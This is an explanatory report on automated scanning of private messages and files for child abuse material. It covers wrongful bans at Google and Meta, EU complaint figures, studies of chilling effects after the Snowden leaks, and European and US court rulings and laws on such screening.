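The EFF guesses that Google has wrongly accused hundreds or thousands of other people. In 2021 the company filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). An error rate of one in a thousand would mean Google wrongly closed about 270 accounts that year, and one in a hundred would mean about 2,700. The EFF's guess is therefore plausible even if Google is nearly always right, but nobody has measured the error rate. The two fathers' cases show that all of Google's checks can fail to clear an innocent parent, who then ends up in a police file.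 They don't show how often this happens, and since Google flagged the two men within a day of each other, one temporary fault may have caused both errors.

The EFF also cites a Facebook study of 150 reported accounts, 75% of which had shared abuse images for "non-malicious" reasons such as outrage or a bad joke. The software had identified the images correctly, so the study is weak evidence that scanning is inaccurate, but it does show that a correct flag can badly mislead police about the person who sent the file.

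### The Instagram bans of 2025

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram or Facebook, many for supposed child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC, and over 36,000 signed a petition. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* follows several of the banned users.

In May, Instagram banned Ryan (not his real name), a former teacher in London, under its child exploitation rules. He spent a month appealing, and in June a human moderator checked the case and upheld the ban. At the end of July Instagram restored the account and wrote, "We're sorry we've got this wrong". Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, the company banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. He got Facebook back two days later but not Instagram. He told the BBC he felt isolated and feared that the police would knock on his door.

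Lucia, a 21-year-old in Texas, lost access to her Instagram account for just over two weeks. Meta did not tell her which post had broken the rules. She guessed that its software had mistaken her and a friend of the same age for children in a photo of them in bikini tops. She appealed, and Meta restored her account without explanation about seven hours after the BBC raised her case.

Meta admitted that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups but denied any wider problem. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025) lists the bans as an AI incident, but its AI-written summary relies on press coverage and adds no independent count. A petition can't show how many bans were wrong either, since some people whom Meta banned for good reason will have signed it. Others had complaints unrelated to child safety. The BBC's examples include a shop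 owner banned over "account integrity" and a cancer patient banned for 12 days under cybersecurity rules.

The reversals are much better evidence, especially Ryan's, because Meta admitted the mistake in writing. In July 2025 the company said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. If 1% of those removals were wrong, more than 6,000 people lost an account unfairly. The users' complaints and Meta's denial are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem.

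These bans are only indirect evidence about private messages, because much of what people post on Instagram is public. They do show how badly an appeal can go even when a person reviews it. Schneider (2025) reports in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* that since July 2025 Meta may disable an account for liking or saving child abuse content, where it previously only restricted some features. If the software wrongly labels a family photo, relatives who liked it could now lose their accounts too. The change came too late to explain Ryan's first ban.

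### What a wrongful report costs

The harm grows as a case moves from the company to the police, and some of it affects people nobody accused. The table includes cases from earlier sections that reached a stage the Google and Meta cases did not.

| Stage | What a person can lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company review | Privacy of pictures that nobody flagged | Google employees looked through Mark's family photos |
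| Account closure | Email, photos, phone number, customers | Mark lost nearly a decade of data |
| Police inquiry | Time, peace of mind | Cassio had to show a detective his messages to a paediatrician |
| Police search | Devices, privacy of the whole household | Officers in the Lowers case seized ten devices from the uploader's family and found nothing illegal on them |
| Arrest | Liberty, schooling | A 13-year-old in Tennessee spent a night in jail over a joke |
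| Afterwards | Data, reputation | Police cleared both fathers, but Google kept their accounts closed |

Losing an account can also mean losing income. A DJ in Calgary told CTV News that Instagram had closed his business account under its child exploitation rules, and that he had heard nothing for about 130 days after appealing. No innocent person in these cases is known to have lost a job or custody of a child, but either could plausibly happen, since an employer or a family court may take an accusation seriously before anyone has disproved it. Lucia, for example, hopes to work as a lawyer in juvenile justice, where an accusation could count against her.

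The harm also depends on who is accused and where. The EFF warns that police who search a parent's files for abuse images may find evidence of drug use and prosecute that instead. It also fears for gay and transgender parents in places where the police are hostile to them, and for users in countries where a suspect cannot expect a fair hearing. The two fathers were lucky that their local police investigated carefully and believed them.

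Records can outlast the investigation. Google keeps the images it reports for as long as the law requires or as long as it needs them to improve its detection tools, whichever is longer. It removes the link to the user's account from images kept to improve the tools. Its policy sets no shorter period for images that the police find innocent. Unless Google corrects the label, it could therefore use a medical photo as an example of abuse when training its software.

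### Complaints to companies and courts

A user's main remedy is an appeal to the company that made the mistake. Users who appeal to Google must agree to let it examine the account's data, and they can add information if they appeal a second time. Publicity worked better for Lucia and the mother in Colorado, but few people can get a newspaper to intervene. Meta also has an Oversight Board, an outside panel that can review only a tiny fraction of disputes over the company's decisions. In a case about a user who had threatened a journalist and whose account Meta had permanently disabled, the board stressed that people who lose their accounts deserve due process.

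EU law requires companies that scan private messages under the temporary exception to offer a complaints procedure. The European Commission collected the results.

| Company | Complaints in 2023 | Reversed | Complaints in 2024 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 297 | 10 accounts (3.4%) | 216 | 19 accounts (8.8%) |
| Meta | About 254,500 | About 11,600 items (4.6%) | About 76,900 | About 1,800 items (2.3%) |
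| Yubo | 1,159 | About 50 accounts (4.3%) | 31 | 0 |
| LinkedIn | 0 | None | 1 | Not stated |
| Microsoft | 0 | None | 0 | None |

Google reported 503 EU accounts for sending abuse material in 2024. If each of the 216 complaints came from a different one of those accounts, 43% of the reported users complained, and Google reinstated about one in 26. It reinstated 19 accounts, almost twice the number of files its reviewers had rejected that year (10). Some of the 19 accounts may have been hijacked, and others may have broken the rules in ways that Google decided did not deserve a permanent ban.

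Complaints to Yubo fell by 97% in a year, while the number of cases it identified fell by only 42%. Yubo described only the 2024 figure as covering suspensions related to child safety, so it may have counted differently in the two years. Microsoft made its 34 reversals without receiving any complaints.

The Commission adds that nobody has reported a complaint to a court. Google turned down 484 complaints across the two years, and none of those users went to court. Supporters of scanning can take this as a sign that serious errors are rare, or that companies correct them on appeal, since an innocent person who has lost ten years of family photos has a strong reason to sue.

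But people might have other reasons not to sue. A lawsuit costs far more than an email account is worth to most people, and it publicly links the plaintiff's name to an accusation of child abuse. A user would also hardly know what to argue if the company had not said which file it flagged. If each wrongly banned user had a 1% chance of suing, there would be a better than one-in-three chance that none of a hundred such users sued.

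The Commission's finding is also limited. Only Google and Yubo gave separate figures for court complaints, so it is unconfirmed whether Meta, which handles by far the most appeals, had any. The reports do not cover file storage or cases outside the EU. The lack of lawsuits is therefore evidence against a very large number of ruined lives among European messaging users, but dozens or even hundreds of mistakes could still have gone uncorrected.

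### Reading less about terrorism after Snowden

Researchers call it a chilling effect when people give up something lawful because they fear the consequences of being watched. One example is the Oklahoma pupil who stopped searching for anything personal on her monitored laptop. The effect is hard to measure because it consists of things people did not do.

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the NSA. They revealed PRISM, a programme for obtaining users' data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. The surveillance had not changed, but the public suddenly knew about it, which gave researchers their best opportunity to compare what people did before and after.

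*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) studied traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles on topics such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", taken from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. A group of 415 people recruited online rated how sensitive each topic was. The data cover 32 months and 81 million page views. Penney fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the leak, then measured the sudden drop between them at the time of the leak.

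| Wikipedia articles | Drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| All 48 terrorism articles | Over 30% |
| The same, without the article on Hamas | Just under 25% |
| The 30 most sensitive, without outliers | 26% |
| Domestic security agencies, without outliers | 19%, not statistically significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Penney left out the Hamas article because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its traffic. Since Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views that month, he attributes only about 10 percentage points of the drop to surveillance, or roughly 290,000 views a month. Views of the terrorism articles had been growing before June and declined afterwards, which he takes as a sign of a lasting effect.

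The comparison with articles on security agencies is less clear. In one version of the analysis, traffic to those articles dropped by 19% and traffic to the terrorism articles by 26%, so the estimated effect was seven percentage points. After a correction for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, the drops were 7% and 25%, and the estimated effect was 18 points.

*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), published in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praises the study's care but notes that it counted only desktop views, while readers were gradually moving to phones. That shift could explain some of the later decline, because Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms. It less convincingly explains the sudden drop in June or the difference between the terrorism and security articles, since readers were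 presumably switching to phones for both groups of articles.

A bigger problem is that the Boston Marathon bombing, seven weeks before the leak, may have temporarily raised interest in terrorism. If so, part of the drop in June was a return to normal.

### Searching for words that might cause trouble

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) covers Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners during 2013. Some terms came from the same government list, some were personally embarrassing, and others were popular. Almost 6,000 people each rated one term for how much trouble it might cause with the government, a friend or others. Marthews and Tucker gave every term, country and week its own baseline, then tested whether searches for sensitive terms fell more than searches for harmless ones after the leak.

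Searches for terms with an above-average risk of causing trouble with the government fell by about two points on an index that averaged 13. The paper puts the drop at roughly 10%, while Penney cites 5% from another version of the study. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend also fell slightly, but only outside the United States.

Marthews and Tucker checked some of the obvious alternative explanations. They repeated the analysis for June 2012, when there was no leak, and found no effect, so the season was probably not the cause. The result also held when they used only the five weeks on either side of the leak, which excludes the Boston bombing. These checks make their evidence for a chilling effect stronger than Penney's, though the effect they found is smaller.

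Google publishes an index of each term's relative popularity rather than the number of searches, so nobody can convert the result into a number of people. Many of the supposedly suspicious terms were innocent, such as "agriculture", and even those on the government's list scored an average of only 1.62 out of 5 for trouble with the government. When an early version of the study appeared, *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called the effect "small but definite" and dismissed a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words as a wild exaggeration.

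Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* reaches a more sceptical conclusion from American data, including searches on Microsoft's Bing. In the week after the leak, the share of users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. By comparison, the birth of Prince George that July added 1.5 points to searches about him in a day. Use of Tor, which hides a person's browsing, grew by no more than 10%, and only for a few weeks. Preibusch concludes that public interest faded quickly even though media coverage continued.

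These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Preibusch measured whether people sought out information and tools to protect their privacy, not whether they avoided sensitive topics. Someone can decide not to look up "dirty bomb" without installing Tor. But if most people had lost interest within weeks, fear of surveillance seems unlikely to have kept them away from Wikipedia articles for over a year. There is therefore quite good evidence for a small immediate effect, but only weak evidence that it lasted.

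In a later book chapter, *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker argue that the debate can move from whether a chilling effect exists to what to do about it. That is reasonable for publicity about government surveillance, but much less clear for a company's scanning of photos for child abuse, which people may think has nothing to do with them.

### What people say they would do

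Surveys can cover private behaviour that leaves no public trace. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 22% of American adults said they had changed their use of technology "a great deal" or "somewhat" since the Snowden leaks. In a 2013 survey by PEN, an American writers' organisation, 28% of the members who responded said they had censored themselves. Both figures are self-reported. People who dislike surveillance may exaggerate their response to it and may also be more likely to answer such a survey. Changing one's email habits could also mean choosing a stronger password, which is not self-censorship.

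An experiment can separate the effect of surveillance from the attitudes of people who worry about it. Elizabeth Stoycheff, a journalism professor, showed 255 participants an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State, according to Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*. Before seeing the post, 121 of them, chosen at random, read a reminder that the NSA monitors citizens' online activities. All participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to comment on, share or like the post, or to write their own. They also said whether they thought most Americans agreed with them and whether they considered surveillance justified.

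The reminder made no measurable difference overall. Stoycheff found an effect only after also accounting for whether participants considered surveillance justified and whether they thought they were in the minority. Among those who had read the reminder and considered surveillance justified, participants who thought they were in the minority were less willing to speak. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports a similar but weaker effect among people who merely tolerated surveillance, and says the two groups made up most of the sample.

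The experiment shouldn't carry much weight by itself, but it is a good reason to run a larger one, because it would be worrying if surveillance silenced unpopular opinions among the people who support it. A pattern that appears only when three factors combine is much more likely to be a fluke than a simple difference between two groups, particularly with only 255 people. The participants also only predicted what they would do, and the reminder, which they saw three times, was far more explicit than anything users normally see.

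### Chatbots and encrypted messages

Much less is known about whether people hold back from chatbots because they fear the company will report them. Recent work mainly covers privacy more broadly. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) is about how people think about privacy while using a chatbot. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) covers people who use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, who are among those who would lose the most if they stopped talking.

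The 2025 study recommends that a chatbot show a gentle warning when a user seems distressed, explaining that it is not a licensed therapist and linking to confidential crisis support. It cites earlier research in which well-timed alerts made users more cautious. This caution helps if it stops someone from revealing their medical history to a company that stores it. But a person with violent or suicidal thoughts might respond by telling nobody, which is what critics of police referrals fear. Researchers cannot distinguish between these outcomes by counting only how much users disclose. They would also have to find out whether the people who held back talked to someone else.

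Researchers could use the disclosures of 2026 as a natural experiment, as they did the Snowden leaks. They could compare conversations before and after the news of Anthropic's report on the Florida woman who used Claude as a diary, or of OpenAI's 200 referrals, and check whether those about anger or self-harm became rarer while those about cooking did not. However, only the companies have the conversations, and because several such stories appeared within weeks of each other, it would be hard to attribute a change to any one of them.

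The most promising test of whether scanning private messages causes self-censorship is the first gap in the EU's permission to scan, when Facebook stopped scanning. The company could check whether Europeans sent more photos or wrote more openly during that time than users elsewhere. No change might only mean that most users never knew about the scanning. Scanning on people's own phones would probably attract far more attention, so its effect on what they write could be larger than any that researchers have measured.

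## What courts have allowed

Courts in Europe and the United States have both limited automated screening. European courts ask whether screening everyone to catch a few people is proportionate, so the number of innocent people flagged can affect the outcome. In American courts, the main question is usually whether the government or a private company did the searching, and error rates matter mainly when police want to open a file that nobody at the company has looked at.

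### The proportionality test in EU law

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life, communications and personal data. A law may restrict these rights only if it defines the restriction, leaves the essence of the right intact and is proportionate. A measure is proportionate if it helps to achieve its aim, no less intrusive measure would work equally well, and the benefit justifies the intrusion. A screening tool with low recall does little to achieve the aim, and low precision means intruding on many more innocent people for the same benefit.

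The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first applied this test in detail to automated screening in 2017, in Opinion 1/15. Under a draft agreement, the EU would send Canada booking data on air passengers, which Canadian software would compare with databases and risk models. The court observed that such analysis always has some margin of error, and it set three conditions. The models must be specific and reliable enough to single out people who might be under reasonable suspicion, they must not discriminate, and a person must re-examine each match individually before the authorities act against a passenger. The court has not set a numerical threshold for reliability, in that opinion or since. It found that the draft agreement failed the test on several points.

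In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the CJEU considered a French law that let the government make telecoms companies automatically scan all their customers' traffic and location data for signs of terrorism. The court called this a particularly serious intrusion because it affected everyone, including people with no connection to terrorism. It allowed such analysis only while a country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, only for a limited time, and only if a court or independent body can review the decision. It also repeated the conditions from Opinion 1/15.

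The court ranks national security above fighting even serious crime, so this exception does not obviously help a government that wants to look for child abuse material. But in the same judgment, the court let governments require providers to keep everyone's IP addresses for a limited time to fight serious crime. One of its reasons was that an IP address may be the only lead in a case of online child abuse. The head of Germany's BKA wants such a rule.

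*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) dealt with the EU's own law on passenger data. The court considered the system suitable for its purpose because it found some real suspects, even though the great majority of its flags were false positives. Its suitability depended on officers checking the matches properly, which the court assumed they would do.

The court was stricter about how the software reaches its results. The law required criteria set in advance, and the court held that this rules out self-learning systems that change their criteria without human review. If nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the officer cannot check the match properly and the passenger may be unable to challenge it in court. A classifier that stops learning before release does not change its own criteria, so the ban as worded may not cover it. But its decisions can be just as hard to explain, so the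 court's reasons apply to it too.

A later case about French copyright enforcement came closest to requiring someone to measure errors. The CJEU (2024) let a public agency link the IP addresses of suspected file-sharers to names, but only with safeguards. If linking an address to a name could tell officials a lot about someone's private life, a court or independent body must approve it beforehand, and that review cannot be fully automated. An outside body must also regularly check how reliably the system detects infringements. Few of the screening systems described so far have had such an independent check.

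### Would general scanning of messages pass?

None of these judgments concerned the content of private messages. In 2021 a member of the German parliament asked its research service whether the limits in *La Quadrature du Net* also apply to scanning for child abuse material. As the German Bundestag's *On the data protection requirements set out in the CJEU judgment* (2021) frames the question, applying them would mean that such scanning could take place only during a threat to national security and could not be permanent.

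The Council Legal Service, which advises the EU's national governments, gave an opinion in April 2023 on the European Commission's proposal for compulsory scanning. According to EDRi, it concluded that orders to scan everyone's messages on a service were a particularly serious intrusion, likely to violate the essence of the right to privacy and to fail the proportionality test. The argument builds on *La Quadrature du Net*, in which the court allowed screening of traffic data for national security only in exceptional circumstances. Scanning messages to fight crime is harder to justify, because their content reveals more than traffic data and fighting crime ranks below national security. The lawyers suggested limiting the orders to people reasonably suspected of some link to child abuse.

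If the only objection to general scanning is that it is disproportionate, a much more accurate tool might make it lawful. But a measure that violates the essence of the right is unlawful whatever its benefits, so if general scanning does that, better accuracy would not make it lawful.

The opinion is not binding, and supporters of scanning point out that the proposal would limit orders to services with a significant risk of abuse. They add that children also have rights under the Charter, and that the CJEU accepts that governments have a duty to protect them. They also argue that when software compares a picture with a list of hashes and finds no match, nobody learns anything about the picture. This last argument is a good answer to the claim that matching known images violates the essence of privacy. It is a much weaker defence of a grooming classifier, which has to analyse what people write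 to each other and will pass some innocent conversations to strangers.

Scarsini's *Chat Control and the Repercussions of Mandatory Communication Detection* lists critics of the proposal besides the Legal Service, including the EU's data protection authorities, the European Parliament's research service and the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board. The CJEU would make the final decision, but it can rule only once there is a law and somebody challenges it.

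### Bulk interception and encryption in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights is separate from the EU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it held that governments may intercept communications in bulk if safeguards cover the whole process. It regards the intrusion as slight when an agency first collects the traffic and increasingly serious as analysts focus on particular people.

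Britain lost on three points. A minister had approved the warrants instead of an independent body, the applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and staff could search for an identifiable person without prior internal approval. The court told governments to assess proportionality at every stage, but it set no standard of accuracy. An agency would therefore not fail the court's test solely because its searches produced 175,000 matches for each useful one, as the BND's did in 2010.

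*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) set a firmer limit. Russia's security service had ordered Telegram to help it decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could do so only by creating a weakness that would affect everyone. The court found that requiring a company to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages is disproportionate and violates the right to private life if it means weakening encryption for all users.

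Opponents of client-side scanning often cite *Podchasov*, but a government could argue that the judgment does not apply, because a scanner that checks a photo before the phone encrypts it leaves the encryption unchanged. Critics can answer that the court was concerned about exposing everyone's messages in order to reach a few, which a scanner on every phone also does. The critics' reading seems closer to the court's reasoning, but the facts differ enough from those in *Podchasov* that either side could win.

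### German rulings on police software

In 2018, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on police cameras in Bavaria that compared the number plates of passing cars with a wanted list. It held that the check intruded on every driver's rights, even when there was no match and the computer deleted the number immediately. By this reasoning, a government scan of private messages intrudes on the rights of everyone whose messages it covers, however low the false positive rate.

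In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a Hamburg law on automated data analysis by the police and gave the state of Hesse until the end of September to rewrite its own. Hesse used software from the American company Palantir to connect police databases, so that officers could find links between people that no single database showed. The court allowed such analysis but held that the more data the police combine, and the more open-ended the method, the stronger the evidence of danger they need before they start. It regarded self-learning systems as especially intrusive and said that lawmakers may have to add precautions against the errors a particular technology is prone to.

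### The private search doctrine in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant to search. The amendment binds only the government, so a company that scans its customers' files on its own initiative cannot violate it, however often its software is wrong. If the company gives the police what it found, the private search doctrine allows them to look at the same things without a warrant. They need a warrant or another legal basis to look further.

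In *Walter v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court limited what the government can search without a warrant after a private party has searched first. A package of films was delivered to the wrong address. The people who opened it read explicit labels on the boxes, tried unsuccessfully to view a film by holding it up to the light, and called the FBI. Agents then watched the films with a projector. The court ruled that the agents had needed a warrant because the people who opened the package had not watched the films.

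In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder, put it back and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent reopened the parcel and tested the powder. The Supreme Court held that reopening the parcel was lawful because there was a "virtual certainty" that the agent would find nothing else of significance, and that the test was lawful because it could show only whether the powder was cocaine.

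If Google's software matches a customer's file with a known abuse image and sends it on unopened, whether a detective needs a warrant to open the file depends on what the match resembles. The detective needs one if the match is like reading the label on a film box, which only suggests what is inside, but not if it is like looking into a parcel.

### The split over unopened files

Federal appeals courts are now evenly divided on whether a warrant is required. The Ninth Circuit required one in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), as did the Second Circuit in *United States v. Maher* (2024) and the Fourth Circuit in *United States v. Lowers* (2026), the case of the misdirected report. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits do not require one, and the Eleventh Circuit agreed with them in *United States v. Brillhart* (July 2026). Three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit left the question open in *United States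 v. Johnson* (2026).

| Court and case | Can police open an unviewed match without a warrant? | How reliability came up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit, *Ackerman* (2016) | Not decided | AOL had matched one attachment, but NCMEC opened the email and three others too | Case sent back |
| Fifth Circuit, *Reddick* (2018) | Yes | Opening the file only confirmed the match | Admitted |
| Sixth Circuit, *Miller* (2020) | Yes | The defendant has to disprove it | Admitted |
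| Ninth Circuit, *Wilson* (2021) | No | The government has to prove it | Excluded |
| Second Circuit, *Maher* (2024) | No | The government has to prove it | Admitted |
| Fourth Circuit, *Lowers* (2026) | No | The government has to prove it and offered no evidence | Admitted |
| Eleventh Circuit, *Brillhart* (2026) | Yes | Undisputed testimony that files with the same hash are the same file | Admitted |
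| D.C. Circuit, *Johnson* (2026) | Not decided | Google's video tool also matches altered copies | Admitted |

In January 2026, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled on a Snapchat video that software had flagged and that police were the first to view. Five of its seven justices applied the private search doctrine, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). After a second ruling, Courthouse News concluded that Wisconsin police may view such tips without a warrant even if nobody has seen the content before them.

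The two sides disagree about what a hash is. The Fourth Circuit calls it an indecipherable serial number that doesn't reveal what the picture shows. On that view, the detective could describe the picture after opening the file because she had learned something the software had not revealed, just as the FBI learned something new in *Walter*. The Eleventh Circuit replies that software calculates a hash from the picture's own data, so it is not like a label attached to a file, and that a person at Google had already judged that picture. On this view, the computer only saved a second person from having to confirm the first person's conclusion.

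The courts also disagree about whose privacy is at stake, because the file Google's reviewer first looked at belonged to someone else. The Fourth Circuit reasons that a defendant could not challenge a search of a stranger's files, so that search cannot reduce the defendant's own privacy. The Eleventh Circuit reasons that the match connects the earlier review to the defendant, because it shows that the same file has appeared in the defendant's account.

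### What "virtual certainty" means for a hash match

The reasoning of the courts that require no warrant depends almost entirely on reliability, because *Jacobsen* set a standard of virtual certainty. The Eleventh Circuit supports its conclusion with figures from earlier cases and reference works, but those figures measure different things.

- A manual gives the chance that two different files share a hash as 1 in 9,223,372,036,854,775,808. That number is exactly 2 to the power of 63, so it comes from the length of a hash and not from counting mistakes.
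- A guide for judges puts the chance for any two sets of data at less than one in a billion.
- A trial court found that files with the same hash are identical with a probability of 99.99%, which would make one match in 10,000 wrong.
- Another case cites an error rate of one in 50 billion, the figure for PhotoDNA that no published test supports.

The first two figures are rates per comparison. If a provider checked ten billion files a year against nine million hashes, the first rate would produce about one false match per century, while a rate of one in a billion would produce 90 million a year. The guide's figure is "less than" one in a billion, so the two are consistent, but only the first is low enough to be reassuring.

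The Eleventh Circuit is right in *Brillhart* that accidental mismatches are practically impossible when files are matched exactly by cryptographic hash. Its ruling depends on testimony that any change to a photo changes the hash. In *Lowers*, however, a Google employee stated that the company's hashing finds "exact or very similar" images. In *Johnson*, the video tool could flag a file if any part of it matched, or if it was a slightly modified copy. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search. Courts have therefore received different descriptions of Google's technology, and *Brillhart* should not be extended to perceptual hashes.

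The burden of proof matters a great deal when there is this little evidence. In *Lowers*, prosecutors told the trial court that no hearing was necessary, so nobody testified about the software. On appeal, the government's lawyer cited 9.2 quintillion, then conceded that no expert had provided the figure. The Fourth Circuit ruled that the trial judge was wrong to take such findings from other cases. In the Sixth Circuit, the same lack of evidence would have counted against the defendant.

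Even a perfect match can flag an image that is not legally abuse material, because a reviewer may have mislabelled the original. For example, the Fourth Circuit cites a 2024 case in which Facebook reported a hash match that did not meet the legal definition, and an FBI agent opened two images without a warrant.

Google's figures for the EU are a better guide to both kinds of error than the length of a hash. In 2024 its reviewers confirmed all but about one in 200 hash matches. At that rate, if errors were independent, reviewers would have had an even chance of rejecting at least one of the 125 files that nobody had opened before the *Lowers* report reached the police. The estimate is rough because the figures come from a different service and errors tend to cluster. Still, a 99.5% confirmation rate is hard to describe as virtual certainty when the police receive files in batches.

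Better evidence would not resolve the whole split. The Fourth Circuit would require a warrant even if the software never made a mistake, partly because the human reviewer still could make one. That seems the sounder rule, because it places little burden on the police. The magistrate judge in *Johnson* thought the flag alone justified a warrant but declined to issue one because he considered it unnecessary. But a judge who approves a warrant based on a match hasn't seen the picture either, so a warrant does more to control the police than to catch false positives.

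### When a reviewer has looked, or nobody ever has

Human review at the company should reduce false positives, but it also removes one of the customer's legal protections. Once an employee has viewed a file, the police can view it without a warrant, even in the circuits that protect users most. Google's employees had looked at the two fathers' medical photos, so the private search doctrine would have let detectives open those photos without a warrant.

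The argument that the computer only repeats a human decision fails if a company reports a classifier's flag without review. The Eleventh Circuit expressly left open whether a private search has to involve a person at some point. Given the error rates that researchers have measured for classifiers, a court would struggle to find virtual certainty, including when software has flagged a conversation as grooming or a threat.

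Defendants seldom benefit from winning the argument about warrants. In *Lowers* the court admitted the evidence because the police found it months later, through a chain of other events. In *Maher* the court admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. In *Johnson* the detective had asked a magistrate judge for a warrant and been told he did not need one. Of the eight appeals in the table, only *Wilson* ended with the court excluding the evidence. Excluding evidence also does little for innocent people, since they are not on trial.

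### Terms of service after *Chatrie*

The government also argues that police need no warrant if users have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their files or have consented to a search. If courts accept this, the reliability of hashes is irrelevant. Google tells its customers that it may analyse their content to detect illegal material.

The Fourth Circuit compares this to a hotel. Guests know that housekeeping has a key and might report what it finds, but they do not expect the police to walk in. The court adds that telephone companies could listen to calls in 1967, yet the Supreme Court held that year in *Katz v. United States* that the FBI could not bug a phone booth without a warrant. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues more broadly that private contracts govern relations between private parties and cannot define rights against the government.

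The Seventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Adam Blocker* in May 2026. The user had accepted Dropbox's terms, which let the company review stored files for unlawful use, and the court treated that acceptance as consent to the search. It acknowledged that three other appeals courts seemed to disagree.

Eight weeks later the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were near a given place at a given time. The court ruled that obtaining even a few hours of a phone's location history is a search, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The 6–3 majority held that people keep their expectation of privacy even if they have opted in to Google's location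 history, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The justices left it to the appeals court to decide whether this particular warrant was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

The user in the Dropbox case has since asked the Supreme Court to hear his appeal. His *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* argues that *Chatrie* rejected the idea that people lose their privacy by authorising a company to collect and use their data. Judge Randolph disagrees in a separate opinion in *Johnson*. He writes that phones record locations automatically, while abuse material gets into an account only because the user puts it there. He also compares Google's software to a drug-sniffing dog. The Supreme Court does not consider a dog's sniff a search when it reveals only the presence of drugs.

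The first argument assumes the file is illegal, which nobody knows until someone opens it. The two fathers also chose to take and store their photos. The comparison with dogs works better for the scan than for opening the file. An exact match gives a yes or a no, as a dog does, but a detective who opens a wrongly flagged file sees somebody's private picture.

*Chatrie* makes the argument from terms of service harder to sustain, but it does not settle whether a hash match counts as a private search, and the Supreme Court has yet to rule on that question. The defendant in the Wisconsin Snapchat case has asked it to, and the justices were due to consider his petition on 28 September (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Gasper v. Wisconsin*, 2026).

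### How the two approaches differ

Number-plate scanners and sniffer dogs both check many people and reveal almost nothing about those they don't flag. The German court still found that scanning plates intrudes on every driver, while under the American rule a dog sniff is not a search. A European court can therefore object to a system that scans everyone even if it is never wrong, whereas an American court might not examine the system until someone it flags is prosecuted.

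US courts give companies almost complete freedom to scan voluntarily, but they could be strict about compulsory scanning. A company that is legally required to scan may count as an agent of the government, and then the Fourth Amendment would apply to the scan itself. In their opinions on hash matching, courts stress that no US law requires Google to look for abuse material. The private search doctrine depends on the scanning being voluntary, which it would no longer be under a law like the European Commission's original proposal.

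European courts can consider how screening affects innocent people, whom American criminal cases leave out, but they usually review a law in general, years after it takes effect. They have also accepted many false positives if a human reviewer checks each one, without figures for how often the reviewer is right, as in *Ligue des droits humains*.

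## Laws that permit, require or limit scanning

Most of the scanning described so far is voluntary, because legislatures have been reluctant to make companies search private messages. EU law forbids such searches but suspends the ban for companies that look for child abuse. US law requires companies to report the abuse material they find, but not to look for it. British law lets the regulator order a service to scan if the software meets an official standard of accuracy.

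### The EU's ban and its temporary exception

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 makes electronic messages confidential. Article 5(1) bars anyone but the users from reading, storing or monitoring a message without the users' consent. Article 6(1) generally requires providers to delete or anonymise traffic data, such as who wrote to whom and when, once they no longer need it to deliver the message. In December 2020 a new legal definition extended both rules to messaging apps, web-based email and internet calls. The directive lets each EU country make exceptions to fight crime, but not all have done so, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026).

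In 2021 the EU itself therefore suspended the two articles for companies that look for child abuse, and it later extended the suspension to 3 April 2026. These companies still need a legal basis under the EU's general data protection law for handling the messages they scan.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to the ePrivacy Directive by two years. According to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), the Parliament wanted the exception to end in August 2027 and to cover less. Talks with the Council, which represents the national governments, failed. On 26 March the Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exception lapsed a week later.

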